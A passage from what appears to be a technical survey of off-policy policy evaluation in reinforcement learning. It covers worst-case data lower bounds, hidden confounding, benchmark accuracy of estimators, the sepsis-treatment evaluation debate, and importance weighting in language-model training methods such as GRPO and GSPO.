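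The data in this proof are separate transitions. No policy could have produced them by running whole trajectories, because taking action 1 would lead to a special state, whose reward would then appear in the data. Wang and colleagues prove another exponential bound for data from a fixed policy, but under a weaker assumption about the value functions.

Learning can require an infeasible amount of data even without random noise. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, lets the learner see the exact reward and transition probabilities for every state-action pair in the data, as if there were infinitely many records of each. The learner can also choose the best set of pairs in advance. In discounted problems with no fixed end, where the value function is linear in d features, the number of pairs needed can grow roughly like $(1/(1-\gamma))^d$, where γ is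 the discount factor. With 20 features and a discount factor of 0.99, Zanette's formula gives at least 3 trillion pairs.

Each record provides one equation for the unknown feature weights θ,

$$\big(\phi(s,a)-\gamma\,\phi(s',a')\big)^{\top}\theta=r ,$$

where φ lists the features of a state-action pair, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If the next pair's features nearly cancel those of the first in some direction, the record reveals almost nothing about θ in that direction. In Zanette's problems, the missing information is in a tiny region whose location depends on the environment. A data set chosen in advance would have to cover every place where this region could be. In the version where the task is to find the best policy, a learner that sees each result before choosing the next trial needs only d + 1 one-step trials.

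This doesn't conflict with the bounds for finite problems, because Zanette's problems have unlimited numbers of state-action pairs. The infinite horizon also matters. If there are only H steps and the records are exact, dH well-chosen pairs are enough, because one can work backward from the last step.

### Good coverage and full trajectories

Both constructions leave the decisive states or actions out of the data. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the problem can remain even when the data include them. Their data contain every state-action pair at least one sixteenth as often as any policy would reach it at any given step. There are only two candidate value functions, one of which is correct for every policy, but the amount of data needed can still grow with the cube root of the number of states.

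In their construction, the evaluation policy's first action leads to a random member of a hidden group of middle states, and the data cover all the middle states equally. States in the group sometimes lead to a reward of 1, while the others sometimes lead to a different outcome, whose reward never appears in the data because no policy can reach it. The table shows the two environments the learner has to tell apart.

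| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the reward from a state in the group | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the other outcome from a state outside it | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward's share of the pooled records | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Other outcome's share of the pooled records | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The evaluation policy earns the reward twice as often in environment 2 as in environment 1, but the pooled data look the same. An estimator can tell the environments apart only if the same middle state appears more than once in the data, which rarely happens when there are many states.

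The proven bound grows slowly with the number of states. With a trillion states, it rules out success only for data sets of up to about 500 records, while a rough calculation suggests that seeing enough repeated states would take about 30 million records. If the state includes continuous measurements, exact repeats may never occur, and then no amount of data is enough without further assumptions.

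The bounds for finite problems grow with the number of states, so they are consistent with this result. Completeness fails because the family would need a different function for every possible hidden group. According to Foster and colleagues, coverage and realizability are enough when transitions are deterministic. They can also be enough with a second family of functions that contains the correct state ratios, though that family may have to be enormous.

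Foster and colleagues used separate transitions and left open whether complete trajectories would help. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that complete trajectories don't help policy evaluation in the worst case. Their problems have two actions, two candidate value functions, and state-action ratios that grow no faster than H³, and a single behavior policy produces the trajectories. Any estimator still needs a number of trajectories exponential in H to reach an accuracy on the order of 1/H.

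An estimator cannot tell two states apart if each appears only once and every candidate function gives them the same value. It has to treat them as a group, and the group can have much worse coverage than the individual states. Jia and colleagues illustrate this with three kinds of state. Under the evaluation policy, kind 1 leads to kind 2 and kind 2 to kind 3, so by the third step every trajectory is in kind 3, for which there are plenty of data. But the candidate functions do not distinguish kinds 1 and 2, and most of the recorded states in that group are of kind 1. The evaluation policy's action therefore appears to keep an agent in the group most of the time.

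With 20 steps, the grouped data suggest that at least 2.6% of the evaluation policy's trajectories end in the group, but at most about one in a million recorded trajectories do. Recording two of the evaluation policy's actions in a row would reveal the mistake. The full proof prevents this by adding steps at which the behavior policy usually reshuffles the state.

Jia and colleagues show that coverage of these groups of states, rather than of individual states, determines how much data the worst case requires. Polynomial bounds therefore hold again if the groups are well covered. The finite-state bounds still hold because they assume that the analyst can tell the states apart and see each one repeatedly.

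### How realistic the worst cases are

One reason to discount these results is that the constructions are fragile. The lock becomes easy if each correct choice earns its own reward and a wrong one has no lasting effect, as in the earlier one-state problem. Many real problems are closer to this easier version. For example, one badly chosen advertisement rarely stops a customer from ever clicking. The other proofs rely on special states that the data leave out, hidden groups that exactly balance each other, or repeated reshuffling.

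Xiao and colleagues see more danger in trusting promising benchmark results too much. They write that these results almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which they consider unrealistic. They still describe learning from fixed data as tractable when the horizon or the number of states is small. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier experiments had shown errors growing from step to step, so their construction is not the only evidence of this problem.

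The two views are compatible, because a worst-case lower bound is not an estimate of how much data a typical problem needs. But an analyst often cannot tell from the data whether a problem is typical. In Wang and colleagues' construction, the records look like those of a harmless problem in which no action earns a reward. Anyone who expects a small data set to be enough therefore needs reasons from outside the data, such as knowledge that treatment effects fade or that a patient can recover from a wrong dose.

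### Actions that nobody tried

Some failures remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. The simplest is an action that the behavior policy never takes. Importance sampling still gives a range for the evaluation policy's return, because the average weight shows how often that policy would stay within the recorded actions. For returns between 0 and 1,

$$E[wG]\ \le\ V(\pi_e)\ \le\ E[wG]+1-E[w].$$

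In the earlier two-visit example where the old policy always showed A on the second visit, the average weight is 0.2, so the new policy's return lies between 0.08 and 0.88. More data would only make the estimates of these two bounds more precise. Assuming that the untried advertisement works like similar ones would narrow the range, but the records can't be used to test that assumption.

### Unrecorded causes

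Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and that doctors can see which ones but don't record it. They give a drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. The drug raises the recovery rate from 20% to 40% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. The overall recovery rate would be 65% if everyone were treated and 50% if no one were. In the records, however, only 45% of the treated patients recover, compared with 74% of the untreated, because the treated patients were already sicker.

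*Hidden confounding* occurs when an unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. Importance weights don't correct it when the analyst has to estimate the action probabilities from the records. For example, doctors might treat each patient with a probability of 90% or 10%, depending on the unrecorded factor, while the records suggest 50% for everyone. Weights based on the correct probabilities would give the right answer, so a company can avoid this problem if its software logs the probabilities it used.

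If the probabilities are unknown, one can assume a limit on how far the hidden factor shifts the odds of treatment. If the limit is a factor of 2 and the recorded odds are 1 to 1, each patient's true odds lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1. The table shows which recovery rates remain possible under different limits, even with unlimited data.

| Assumed limit on the shift in odds | Treating everyone | Treating no one |
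|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden factor) | 45% | 74% |
| 2 | 34–59% | 61–81% |
| 9 (correct in this example) | 25–69% | 41–86% |
| True rate | 65% | 50% |

With a limit of 2, treating no one still appears better in the analysis. With the correct limit, the ranges contain the true rates but overlap too much to choose between the policies. The correct limit can't be determined from the records, so a doctor or someone else who knows about the decisions would have to suggest one.

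Longer trajectories make this much worse. If a hidden factor can double or halve the odds at each of 20 decisions, and the recorded odds are always 1 to 1, a trajectory's true weight can be about 3,300 times the calculated one. If the factor affects only one decision, the true weight can be at most 1.5 times as large. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) therefore derives worst-case bounds for hidden factors that affect a single decision. The researchers consider this a reasonable model in several settings, including parts of healthcare. In simulations of sepsis treatment and of developmental support for autistic children, their method showed that some conclusions did not hold under hidden confounding and certified others as robust.

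*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies the range of possible values for processes with no fixed end and demonstrates its approach on a gridworld. In *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022), the hidden factor is part of a state that can change from step to step. The behavior policy uses the whole state, but the evaluation policy uses only the recorded part.

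### Incomplete observations

If the record omits part of the state but the behavior policy didn't use that part either, trajectory weights still give the right answer. In that case, the amount of data needed can again grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

Polynomial bounds can be possible again if the last k observations and actions contain everything that matters for the future, because an analyst can then treat this recent history as the state. The average squared weight can still grow exponentially with k, though no longer with the length of the trajectory, so this works only if k is small. The data also have to contain the recent histories that the evaluation policy would produce.

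### Changes after recording

The environment may also have changed since the records were collected. If each step's outcome probabilities have shifted by at most η in total variation (the largest change in the probability of any event), the expected return of a policy with L decisions can have fallen by at most Lη. Subtracting Lη from an exact lower bound therefore keeps it valid, but this correction is large relative to small improvements. In the advertising test with ten visits, the new policy raised the click-through rate by 0.064 percentage points, so a shift of less than 0.01 percentage points per visit could cancel the gain.

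A comparison between two policies is sometimes more robust than the estimate of either policy's value. If all click rates fall by a fifth, the better policy is still better. But if bacteria become resistant to one drug and not another, the ranking can reverse.

Using only recent data reduces the error from gradual change but increases the error from chance. Suppose that a hospital network records 1,000 trajectories a day, that the weighted returns have a standard deviation of 2, and that the new policy's expected return falls steadily by 0.001 per day. Using the last 20 days of records gives the smallest typical error, about 0.017, compared with about 0.18 for a full year. Keeping older records can't reduce the error below 0.017, though collecting more trajectories per day can. Comparing recent records with older ones can reveal gradual change, but only for the states and actions that the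 old policy still produces.

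## How accurate are the methods on benchmarks and real records?

On simulated benchmarks, no method is accurate across all problems, though several rank policies well even when their estimates of the returns are wrong. In a study of intensive care records, only about 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test set provided any information about the new policy. The most convincing results come from recommendation systems, where each record covers one decision and the software logs how likely it was to make each choice.

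### Thirty-three estimators in eight environments

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, with horizons from 2 decisions on a small graph to 1,000 in Enduro, an Atari racing game. They varied the amount of data and the difference between the policies, ran each experiment ten times, and estimated the true return from 10,000 runs of the evaluation policy.

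No method was consistently the most accurate. The table shows how often some of the recommended methods came within 10% of the best result, and the situations each is recommended for.

| Method | Near the best | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q-evaluation | 30.0% | a badly misspecified model |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 23.7% | random environments, very different policies |
| Long-run state ratios | 19.0% | long horizons, similar policies |
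| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 4.7% | short horizons, similar policies |

Even the best of these methods was far from the top in most experiments, so an analyst who uses one method for every problem will often choose badly. Learned models did well in small environments with plenty of data, but were among the worst methods when the state was an image. In Enduro, no regression-based method was clearly more accurate than the average return in the old data, an estimate that ignores the new policy.

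Voloshin and colleagues also tested the common belief that a long horizon is the main cause of failure. They started with a short horizon and similar policies, then either lengthened the horizon or made the policies more different, choosing the changes so that the largest possible importance weight was the same in both cases. The estimates became about 10 times less accurate with the longer horizon and about 100 times less accurate with the more different policies.

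The average squared weight helps explain this. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions by coin flip. One new policy picks the first action 90% of the time over four decisions, and another picks it about 58% of the time over 16 decisions. The largest possible weight is about 10.5 in both cases, but the average squared weight is 7.2 in the first and only 1.5 in the second. A few large differences between the old and new policies are therefore worse than many small ones, even if the most extreme trajectory gets the same weight.

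### Ranking policies and estimating their returns

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) uses harder problems, mostly simulated robots with continuous movements. Each task comes with 10 to 96 policies, and at least 1,000 runs of each policy establish its true return. The benchmark omits the behavior policy's action probabilities because many companies cannot log them, so methods that need these probabilities have to estimate them.

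The benchmark measures absolute error and rank correlation separately. A rank correlation of 1 means the estimates put the policies in the right order, 0 means the estimated order is unrelated to the true order, and −1 means the order is reversed. The table gives the median over nine control tasks with 40,000 to 3 million recorded steps each. Returns in these tasks are at most about 200.

| Method | Absolute error | Rank correlation |
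|---|---|---|
| Learned model, predicting one state variable at a time | 9.7 | 0.90 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, predicting a distribution of returns | 12.7 | 0.69 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 24.6 | 0.55 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, standard version | 27.9 | 0.70 |
| Learned model, standard version | 30.1 | 0.64 |
| State-action ratios (DICE) | 31.4 | −0.11 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 44.3 | −0.17 |
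| State-action ratios (variational power method) | 46.2 | 0.01 |

The best learned model did well here, although learned models had done poorly on images in the earlier study. The two versions of fitted Q-evaluation ranked the policies about equally well, but the standard version's error was more than twice as large. On a task where a simulated human runs, weighted importance sampling ranked the policies well but had a large error (rank correlation 0.91, error 28). On a task where a robot arm inserts a ball, the best learned model had a smaller error than standard fitted Q-evaluation (17 compared with 36) but ranked the policies much worse (rank correlation −0.33 compared with 0.70).

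Ranking can succeed when estimation fails because errors that all the policies share don't change their order. Write the estimate for policy i as

$$\hat V_i=V_i+b+e_i ,$$

where b is an error common to all the policies and $e_i$ is specific to one. If three policies have true returns of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and the estimates are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, every estimate is far too high but the ranking is perfect. The reverse can happen when a model gives every policy nearly the same value. Its errors may be small on average while the order is wrong, and Fu and colleagues observed this in the learned model's failures.

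Ranking also gets easier when the candidate policies differ a lot. If the errors in their estimated returns are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, two policies whose returns differ by 0.5 are ranked correctly 96% of the time. If they differ by 0.05, this falls to 57%. Many of the benchmark's policies are snapshots taken during training, which range from nearly random to expert, so ranking them well is little evidence that a method can choose between two sensible medical protocols.

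A good ranking isn't enough for safe policy improvement either. The estimate of the old policy's return is the average return in the data, which doesn't include the common error b. If b is 0.3, a method can rank all the new candidates correctly and still make every one of them look better than the old policy, even when the old policy is the best.

A second group of tasks used data from random exploration, human demonstrations and partly trained policies. Its evaluation policies came from separate training runs, so they were less likely to visit the states in the data. The rank correlation was 0.25, compared with 0.69 in the first group. In mazes where a four-legged robot earns a reward only at the goal, no method estimated returns well, and only importance sampling had a rank correlation consistently above zero.

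### More recent benchmarks

A simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) isolates the effect of the horizon. It models a program that decides at regular intervals whether a family should get an extra visit. Families move between five levels of functioning. Under the old policy, the probability of a visit is between 20% and 60%, depending on the family's level. Under the new policy, it is 90% at the two lowest levels and 10% at the other three.

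The study compares seven estimators on the same data and reports the variance of the state ratios at several horizons. These figures match the sum of the per-step variances, so the variance at any single step stays near or below 0.1. The last two columns give a rough calculation, based on the study's settings, for an estimator that weights whole trajectories.

| Decisions | State-ratio variance, all steps | Average squared trajectory weight | Effective sample size from 500 trajectories |
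|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 | 3.8 | 130 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 15 | 32 |
| 16 | 1.27 | 260 | 2 |
| 32 | 2.92 | 73,000 | less than 1 |
| 64 | 6.28 | 5.8 billion | less than 1 |

With 500 trajectories, whole-trajectory weights are useful when each trajectory has 8 decisions but not when it has 16, while state ratios still work at 64. This problem suits state ratios unusually well because it has only five states, the old policy visits all of them, and the record contains everything that matters.

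Benchmarks that compare estimates with known true values generally need synthetic or partly synthetic data because, as *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) points out, ordinary logs don't contain the outcomes of actions that nobody took. Such data usually satisfy the assumptions that are hardest to check in real records, such as the absence of hidden causes.

### How often confidence intervals contain the truth

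The two large benchmarks measured the errors of point estimates and did not test confidence intervals. The ten repetitions in the study by Voloshin and colleagues would have been too few to test them, because an interval that contains the truth only 80% of the time still has an 11% chance of containing it in all ten trials. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* checks its estimators' standard errors over 1,000 repetitions, which is enough to measure a coverage rate near 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

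The best measurements of error rates are still the small experiments from earlier sections, in which Thomas ran 100 trials per setting and Hanna and colleagues ran 400. They tested lower bounds, which are easier to get right than two-sided intervals. In the two-visit advertising example, the new policy's true return is 0.8, but most of it comes from users who saw the second advertisement twice, and only one recorded user in 25 did. A sample of 25 users has a 36% chance of containing none of them. A 95% t-interval then lies entirely below 0.8, so it contains the true return at most 64% of the time. The lower bound is still correct in samples with no such users, because it is below 0.8.

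This kind of error is acceptable to a company that only wants to avoid a bad change, but not to a hospital that wants to know how many patients would survive. Weighted importance sampling can also overestimate, which is dangerous. In Thomas's gridworld, its bounds exceeded the true return.

### Treating sepsis in intensive care

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy, learned from hospital records, that recommends doses of both.

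"The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care" uses 17,083 intensive care admissions from one Boston hospital to develop a treatment policy, and 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals to test it. It divides up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, giving up to 18 decisions. At each step, the patient is in one of 750 states, and the policy chooses among 25 combinations of doses. The only reward comes at the end, +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99.

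Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models from different samples of the Boston data. They used weighted importance sampling and the bootstrap to estimate the value of each model's policy, and chose the model with the highest 95% lower bound. On the other hospitals' records, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the doctors' policy. They concluded that the learned policy's value was on average reliably higher.

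Testing the chosen policy on separate hospitals was a good precaution against the multiple comparisons problem, but the policy's estimated value of 84.5 is hard to believe. After 18 steps of discounting, survival is worth about 84.3. Hospital mortality in the test data was 16.4%, which gives an average value of about 57, close to the estimate for the doctors. An average of 84.5 would mean that almost no patients die under the learned policy. Shorter stays are discounted less, but even if every stay had only 14 steps, the implied mortality would be about 2%.

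Such a result is possible if a few survivors have nearly all the weight. The learned policy recommends a single combination of doses at each step, so a patient whose doctor ever chose a different one would normally get a weight of zero. To use all the records, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened policy that follows the recommendation 99% of the time. If the other 24 combinations share the remaining 1% equally, each is about 2,400 times less likely than the recommended one. A single disagreement then typically reduces a patient's weight about 2,400-fold, effectively to zero.

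Treatment rarely matches the recommendations at every step. The vasopressor dose was close to the recommended one 58% of the time. If agreement were independent from step to step, only about 4 of the 79,073 patients would match on vasopressors for 18 steps, and fewer would also match on fluids. But agreement is probably concentrated among patients who needed little or no vasopressor, and they are not typical of patients with sepsis.

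### What remains after weighting

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this problem directly. Their paper appeared a few months before the 2018 policy, and Komorowski was one of its authors, although people often cite it as a critique of that policy. It tests a similar policy that the group learned from 19,275 patients in the same Boston database.

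Gottesman and colleagues trained on 80% of the patients and tested on the remaining 3,855, repeating this with 50 random splits. On average, only 25 of the test patients had a weight above zero. They call this number the effective sample size, but the definition given earlier would produce a smaller number because the 25 weights are not equal. The patients with weights above zero also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients.

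Following the doctors as closely as possible did not help much. A policy that always gives the dose most doctors would choose in each state still matched only 167 patients, with an average of 6 steps.

Twenty-five patients are far too few to detect a realistic improvement. With mortality around 21%, as in this group, the 95% margin of error would be about 16 percentage points even if all 25 were weighted equally. Showing that a policy with 18% mortality is better than the doctors would take about 440 equally weighted patients, or roughly 68,000 test patients at the same rate of agreement.

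The choice of estimator also changed the conclusion:

- **Unweighted importance sampling** gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.
- **The learned model** put the new policy at about 70, compared with 30 for the doctors. With the discount factor used here, a value of 50 already corresponds to no deaths.
- **The weighted doubly robust estimator** favored the new policy, but it relied on the same optimistic model.
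- **Weighted per-decision importance sampling** showed no clear advantage for the new policy and ranked a policy of never treating anyone highest.

The last result arose because only the records of patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors match a policy of never treating, and these patients were less ill to begin with. In theory, the weights correct for this by giving more weight to severely ill patients who went untreated, but there are hardly any such patients.

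The learning algorithm made a similar mistake. It tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat these patients aggressively and many still die, so the recorded treatments looked bad, and the algorithm chose treatments that doctors had rarely or never tried. To guard against this, Komorowski and colleagues excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. This removes the rarest choices, but, as with SPIBB's low thresholds, a rare disaster can easily be absent from five records.

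Another piece of evidence for the 2018 policy is weak. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, and it rose as the doses moved further away. Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped pattern for their own policy, for a policy that chose doses at random, and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often. Most recommended doses are small compared with the highest ones given, so the patients whose doses are far from the recommendation are mostly very ill, whatever the policy.

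The policy was also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states by similarity and changed only the random starting point of the sorting, the resulting policies recommended the same treatment 26% of the time. More accurate evaluation would not fix this, because researchers would still not know which of the many policies to evaluate.

### What sepsis researchers changed

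Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors do and that allow several treatments at each step. This can greatly increase the share of patients whose treatment matches the policy. If doctors pick a policy's single recommended treatment half of the time, about one patient in 8,000 matches for 13 steps. If the policy allows four treatments and doctors pick one of them 90% of the time, about one patient in four does.

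*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses a model that can identify several plausible treatments for one decision. The paper still evaluates the policy with weighted importance sampling. In addition to the large final reward for survival, it gives smaller, earlier rewards for changes in an organ-failure score. Earlier rewards can help when the estimator uses per-decision weights, but the largest reward still comes at the end, and a better score after four hours does not guarantee survival.

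*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines the length of a time step, which also affects how much data is needed. Seventy-two hours of treatment contain 72 decisions with one-hour steps, 18 with four-hour steps and 9 with eight-hour steps. Longer steps leave fewer ratios to multiply, but the policy reacts more slowly, and each step combines several treatment decisions that doctors made separately.

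None of these changes shows whether a policy would save lives. Komorowski and colleagues themselves call for clinical trials with real-time data.

### Recommendations checked by live tests

Websites can check their estimates by running the new policy. Li, Chu and colleagues (2011) did this in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, using records from Yahoo's front page, which had shown some visitors randomly chosen articles. Their method, called *replay*, keeps only the visits on which the new algorithm would have chosen the article the visitor saw, and calculates the click rate from those visits. They compared these estimates with the click rates of several algorithms on live traffic and found that the method was accurate.

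This works because the problem avoids almost all the difficulties of the sepsis case. Each visit involves one decision, the click follows immediately, and the probability of showing each article is known because the site chose articles at random. With 20 articles, the article shown matches the new policy's choice in about one visit in 20, so a million recorded visits leave about 50,000 for the estimate. At a click rate of 4%, that gives a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points. In the sepsis case, if doctors chose at random among 25 treatments, a patient's treatment would match a fixed policy for 13 steps about once in 10<sup>18</sup> cases.

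Even a single decision can be hard to evaluate when there are many options. An advertisement that shows six of 20 products in order has almost 28 million possible versions, so the version in the log rarely matches the one a new policy would choose. *Offline A/B Testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) compared several estimators with the results of live tests on a commercial recommendation system. Only the live results could show that standard methods that cap or normalize the importance weights were not accurate enough, while two new estimators that model the bias from capping were accurate.

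Both cases involve separate decisions, so they support the claim of tractability only for decisions of that kind. Thomas tested longer advertising trajectories only in a simulator.

### Which features predict accuracy

The difference between the policies is the best single predictor of accuracy. It had the larger effect in the controlled comparison by Voloshin and colleagues, and it probably explains much of the gap between the two groups of tasks in Fu and colleagues' benchmark, although the data in those groups also differed in other ways. An analyst can often measure this difference before looking at any outcomes by calculating the importance weights. In the sepsis study, an analyst could have learned from the weights alone that only 25 patients were useful.

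Every method becomes less accurate over a long horizon, especially those that use trajectory weights. Voloshin and colleagues found that methods based on regression can also fail at 1,000 decisions, so avoiding trajectory weights does not guarantee a reliable estimate.

Knowing the action probabilities matters more as the horizon grows. If the estimated probability of each recorded treatment is 10% too low, a patient's importance weight is about 11% too high after one decision and almost four times its correct value after 13. Voloshin and colleagues found that when the behavior policy had to be estimated from little data, estimators that use weights could do worse than fitted Q-evaluation alone. With more data, the estimated probabilities improved and the weighted estimators did as well as fitted Q-evaluation.

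Rare or late rewards make these problems worse because there are fewer informative outcomes, and those often occur where the weights are most extreme. Voloshin and colleagues found that methods using trajectory weights are sensitive to sparse rewards, and both the maze tasks and the sepsis study had a reward only at the end. In diabetes, blood sugar provides feedback within hours of every dose, so a study of the same length would have many more informative outcomes.

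## What happens with language models, whose outputs run to thousands of steps?

Importance weights can rarely show how well a new language model would perform, because even slight differences between two models multiply over thousands of steps. Training methods still use the weights, but in biased versions that work only for small changes to the model. Developers can usually evaluate a new model by running it on old prompts instead, and the main problem is then scoring its answers.

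### An answer as a trajectory

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is a policy, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. An answer of 2,000 tokens is therefore a trajectory with 2,000 decisions. The reward usually comes at the end, when a person or program scores the whole answer.

Suppose a new model is 1% more likely than the old one to produce each token of a recorded 2,000-token answer. The answer's importance weight is then 1.01<sup>2,000</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>8</sup>. In practice, some of the per-token probability ratios are above 1 and others are below, so they partly cancel. But the average squared weight still grows by a factor of 1 + χ² per token, where χ² is the average squared difference between the ratio and 1. If the ratios typically differ from 1 by 10%, this factor is 1.01.

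| Typical difference of a token's ratio from 1 | Average squared weight, 200 tokens | Average squared weight, 2,000 tokens | Effective sample size from 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02 | 1.2 | 82,000 |
| 3% | 1.2 | 6 | 17,000 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 150 | 680 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> | less than 1 |

Estimators that pool records from the same state don't help, because the state contains the whole text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. But once a token is chosen, the next state is certain. If the same answer also always gets the same score, Jiang and Li's variance limit doesn't rule out a low-variance estimate from a method that predicts scores accurately.

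### Weights in training

During training, a developer generates a batch of answers, scores them and uses them to update the model several times. After the first update, the answers come from an older version of the model. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a widely used method, compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt, then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

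The table compares GRPO's weight with three others, for the 1,000th token of a 2,000-token answer in which every ratio is 1.01.

| Weight | Calculation | Value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight for the whole answer | product of all ratios | 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> | nothing |
| Cumulative | product of the ratios so far | 21,000 | later tokens |
| GRPO | this token's ratio | 1.01 | all other tokens |
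| Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) | geometric mean of all ratios | 1.01 | the effect of length |

GRPO also *clips* its weights, which means a token stops contributing to the update once earlier updates have made it, say, 27% more likely in a good answer or 20% less likely in a bad one. According to *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), GRPO's weight is biased because it ignores how likely the new model was to write the text before each token.

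GSPO comes from Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. For an answer y with |y| tokens, its weight is

$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

Without the exponent, a few tokens could make the weight fluctuate dramatically, and answers of different lengths would need different clipping limits. GSPO clips the weight of each whole answer, to between 0.9997 and 1.0004 in the paper's experiments. These limits let a 2,000-token answer become about 2.2 times as likely or about half as likely.

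In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, GSPO achieved better benchmark results than GRPO with the same amount of computation, even though it clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens. The model was a *mixture of experts*, which uses only some of its parts (the experts) for each token. After each update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer changed, so the token ratios fluctuated sharply. GRPO trained properly only when the researchers reused the experts chosen before the update, which GSPO did not need.

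Zheng, Liu and colleagues called GRPO's objective "ill-posed". A few months later, several of the same researchers gave token weights a justification. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), they write each ratio as 1 + δ<sub>t</sub> and show that, when all the differences are small,

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t .$$

When every ratio is close to 1, token weights push the model in nearly the same direction as the exact weight. If every ratio is 1.0001, the exact weight over 2,000 tokens is 1.22 and the approximation gives 1.20. If every ratio is 1.01, the approximation gives 21 instead of 4 × 10<sup>8</sup>. The bias is therefore tolerable as long as each batch changes the model only slightly. The updated model generates the next batch, so the difference between the model being trained and the one that produced the data starts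 again from near zero.

The experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. The basic method with token weights was the most stable when each batch was used for a single update. Reusing batches for several updates required both clipping and keeping the old choice of experts for training to stay stable.

Zhang and colleagues instead use the cumulative weight, which works like per-decision importance sampling. They prove it is unbiased if each token's credit depends only on the text up to that token. The proof doesn't apply to their algorithm, because the algorithm gives every token the same credit, based on the final score, and clips the weights. The algorithm still had the best average results on mathematics problems with both model sizes they tested.

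### Differences between generating and training software

Training is off-policy even before the first update, because developers usually generate text with one program and train with another. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the two programs can assign very different probabilities to the same token, even when they run the same model. For some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. Their remedy, truncated importance sampling, weights each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a fixed cap. Several open-source training frameworks adopted it within three weeks.

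Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why a cap is necessary. They compared the probabilities that the two programs gave each token in a mixture-of-experts model. The ratio of the probabilities averaged about 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million, so a few tokens dominated. Weighting by the full ratio raised their upper bound on an update's squared error to more than 20 times the bound without weights. That comparison omits the bias from leaving the weights out.

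A fixed cap mainly affects tokens that the model was unsure about. Yu and colleagues make the cap tighter for high-probability tokens, which spreads the bias more evenly. Their method had the highest average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested, and every positive setting of the cap did better than no correction. But even the uncapped ratio corrects only for the probability of the next token, not for that of the text before it.

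*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* and *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) attribute stable training to limiting how far each update moves the model, so the importance weights may not be the main reason for it. In the second paper's experiments, a method with neither importance weights nor clipping was stable only with a strong penalty on such movement.

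### Why training weights give no confidence bound

A lower bound on performance needs an estimate that is right on average or errs in a known direction. A truncated estimate can meet this requirement. The CUT inequality truncates the product of the exact weight and a return that cannot be negative, so truncation can only lower the estimate. The training methods leave out most of the exact weight and multiply the rest by a score that is negative for below-average answers, so their errors can go either way.

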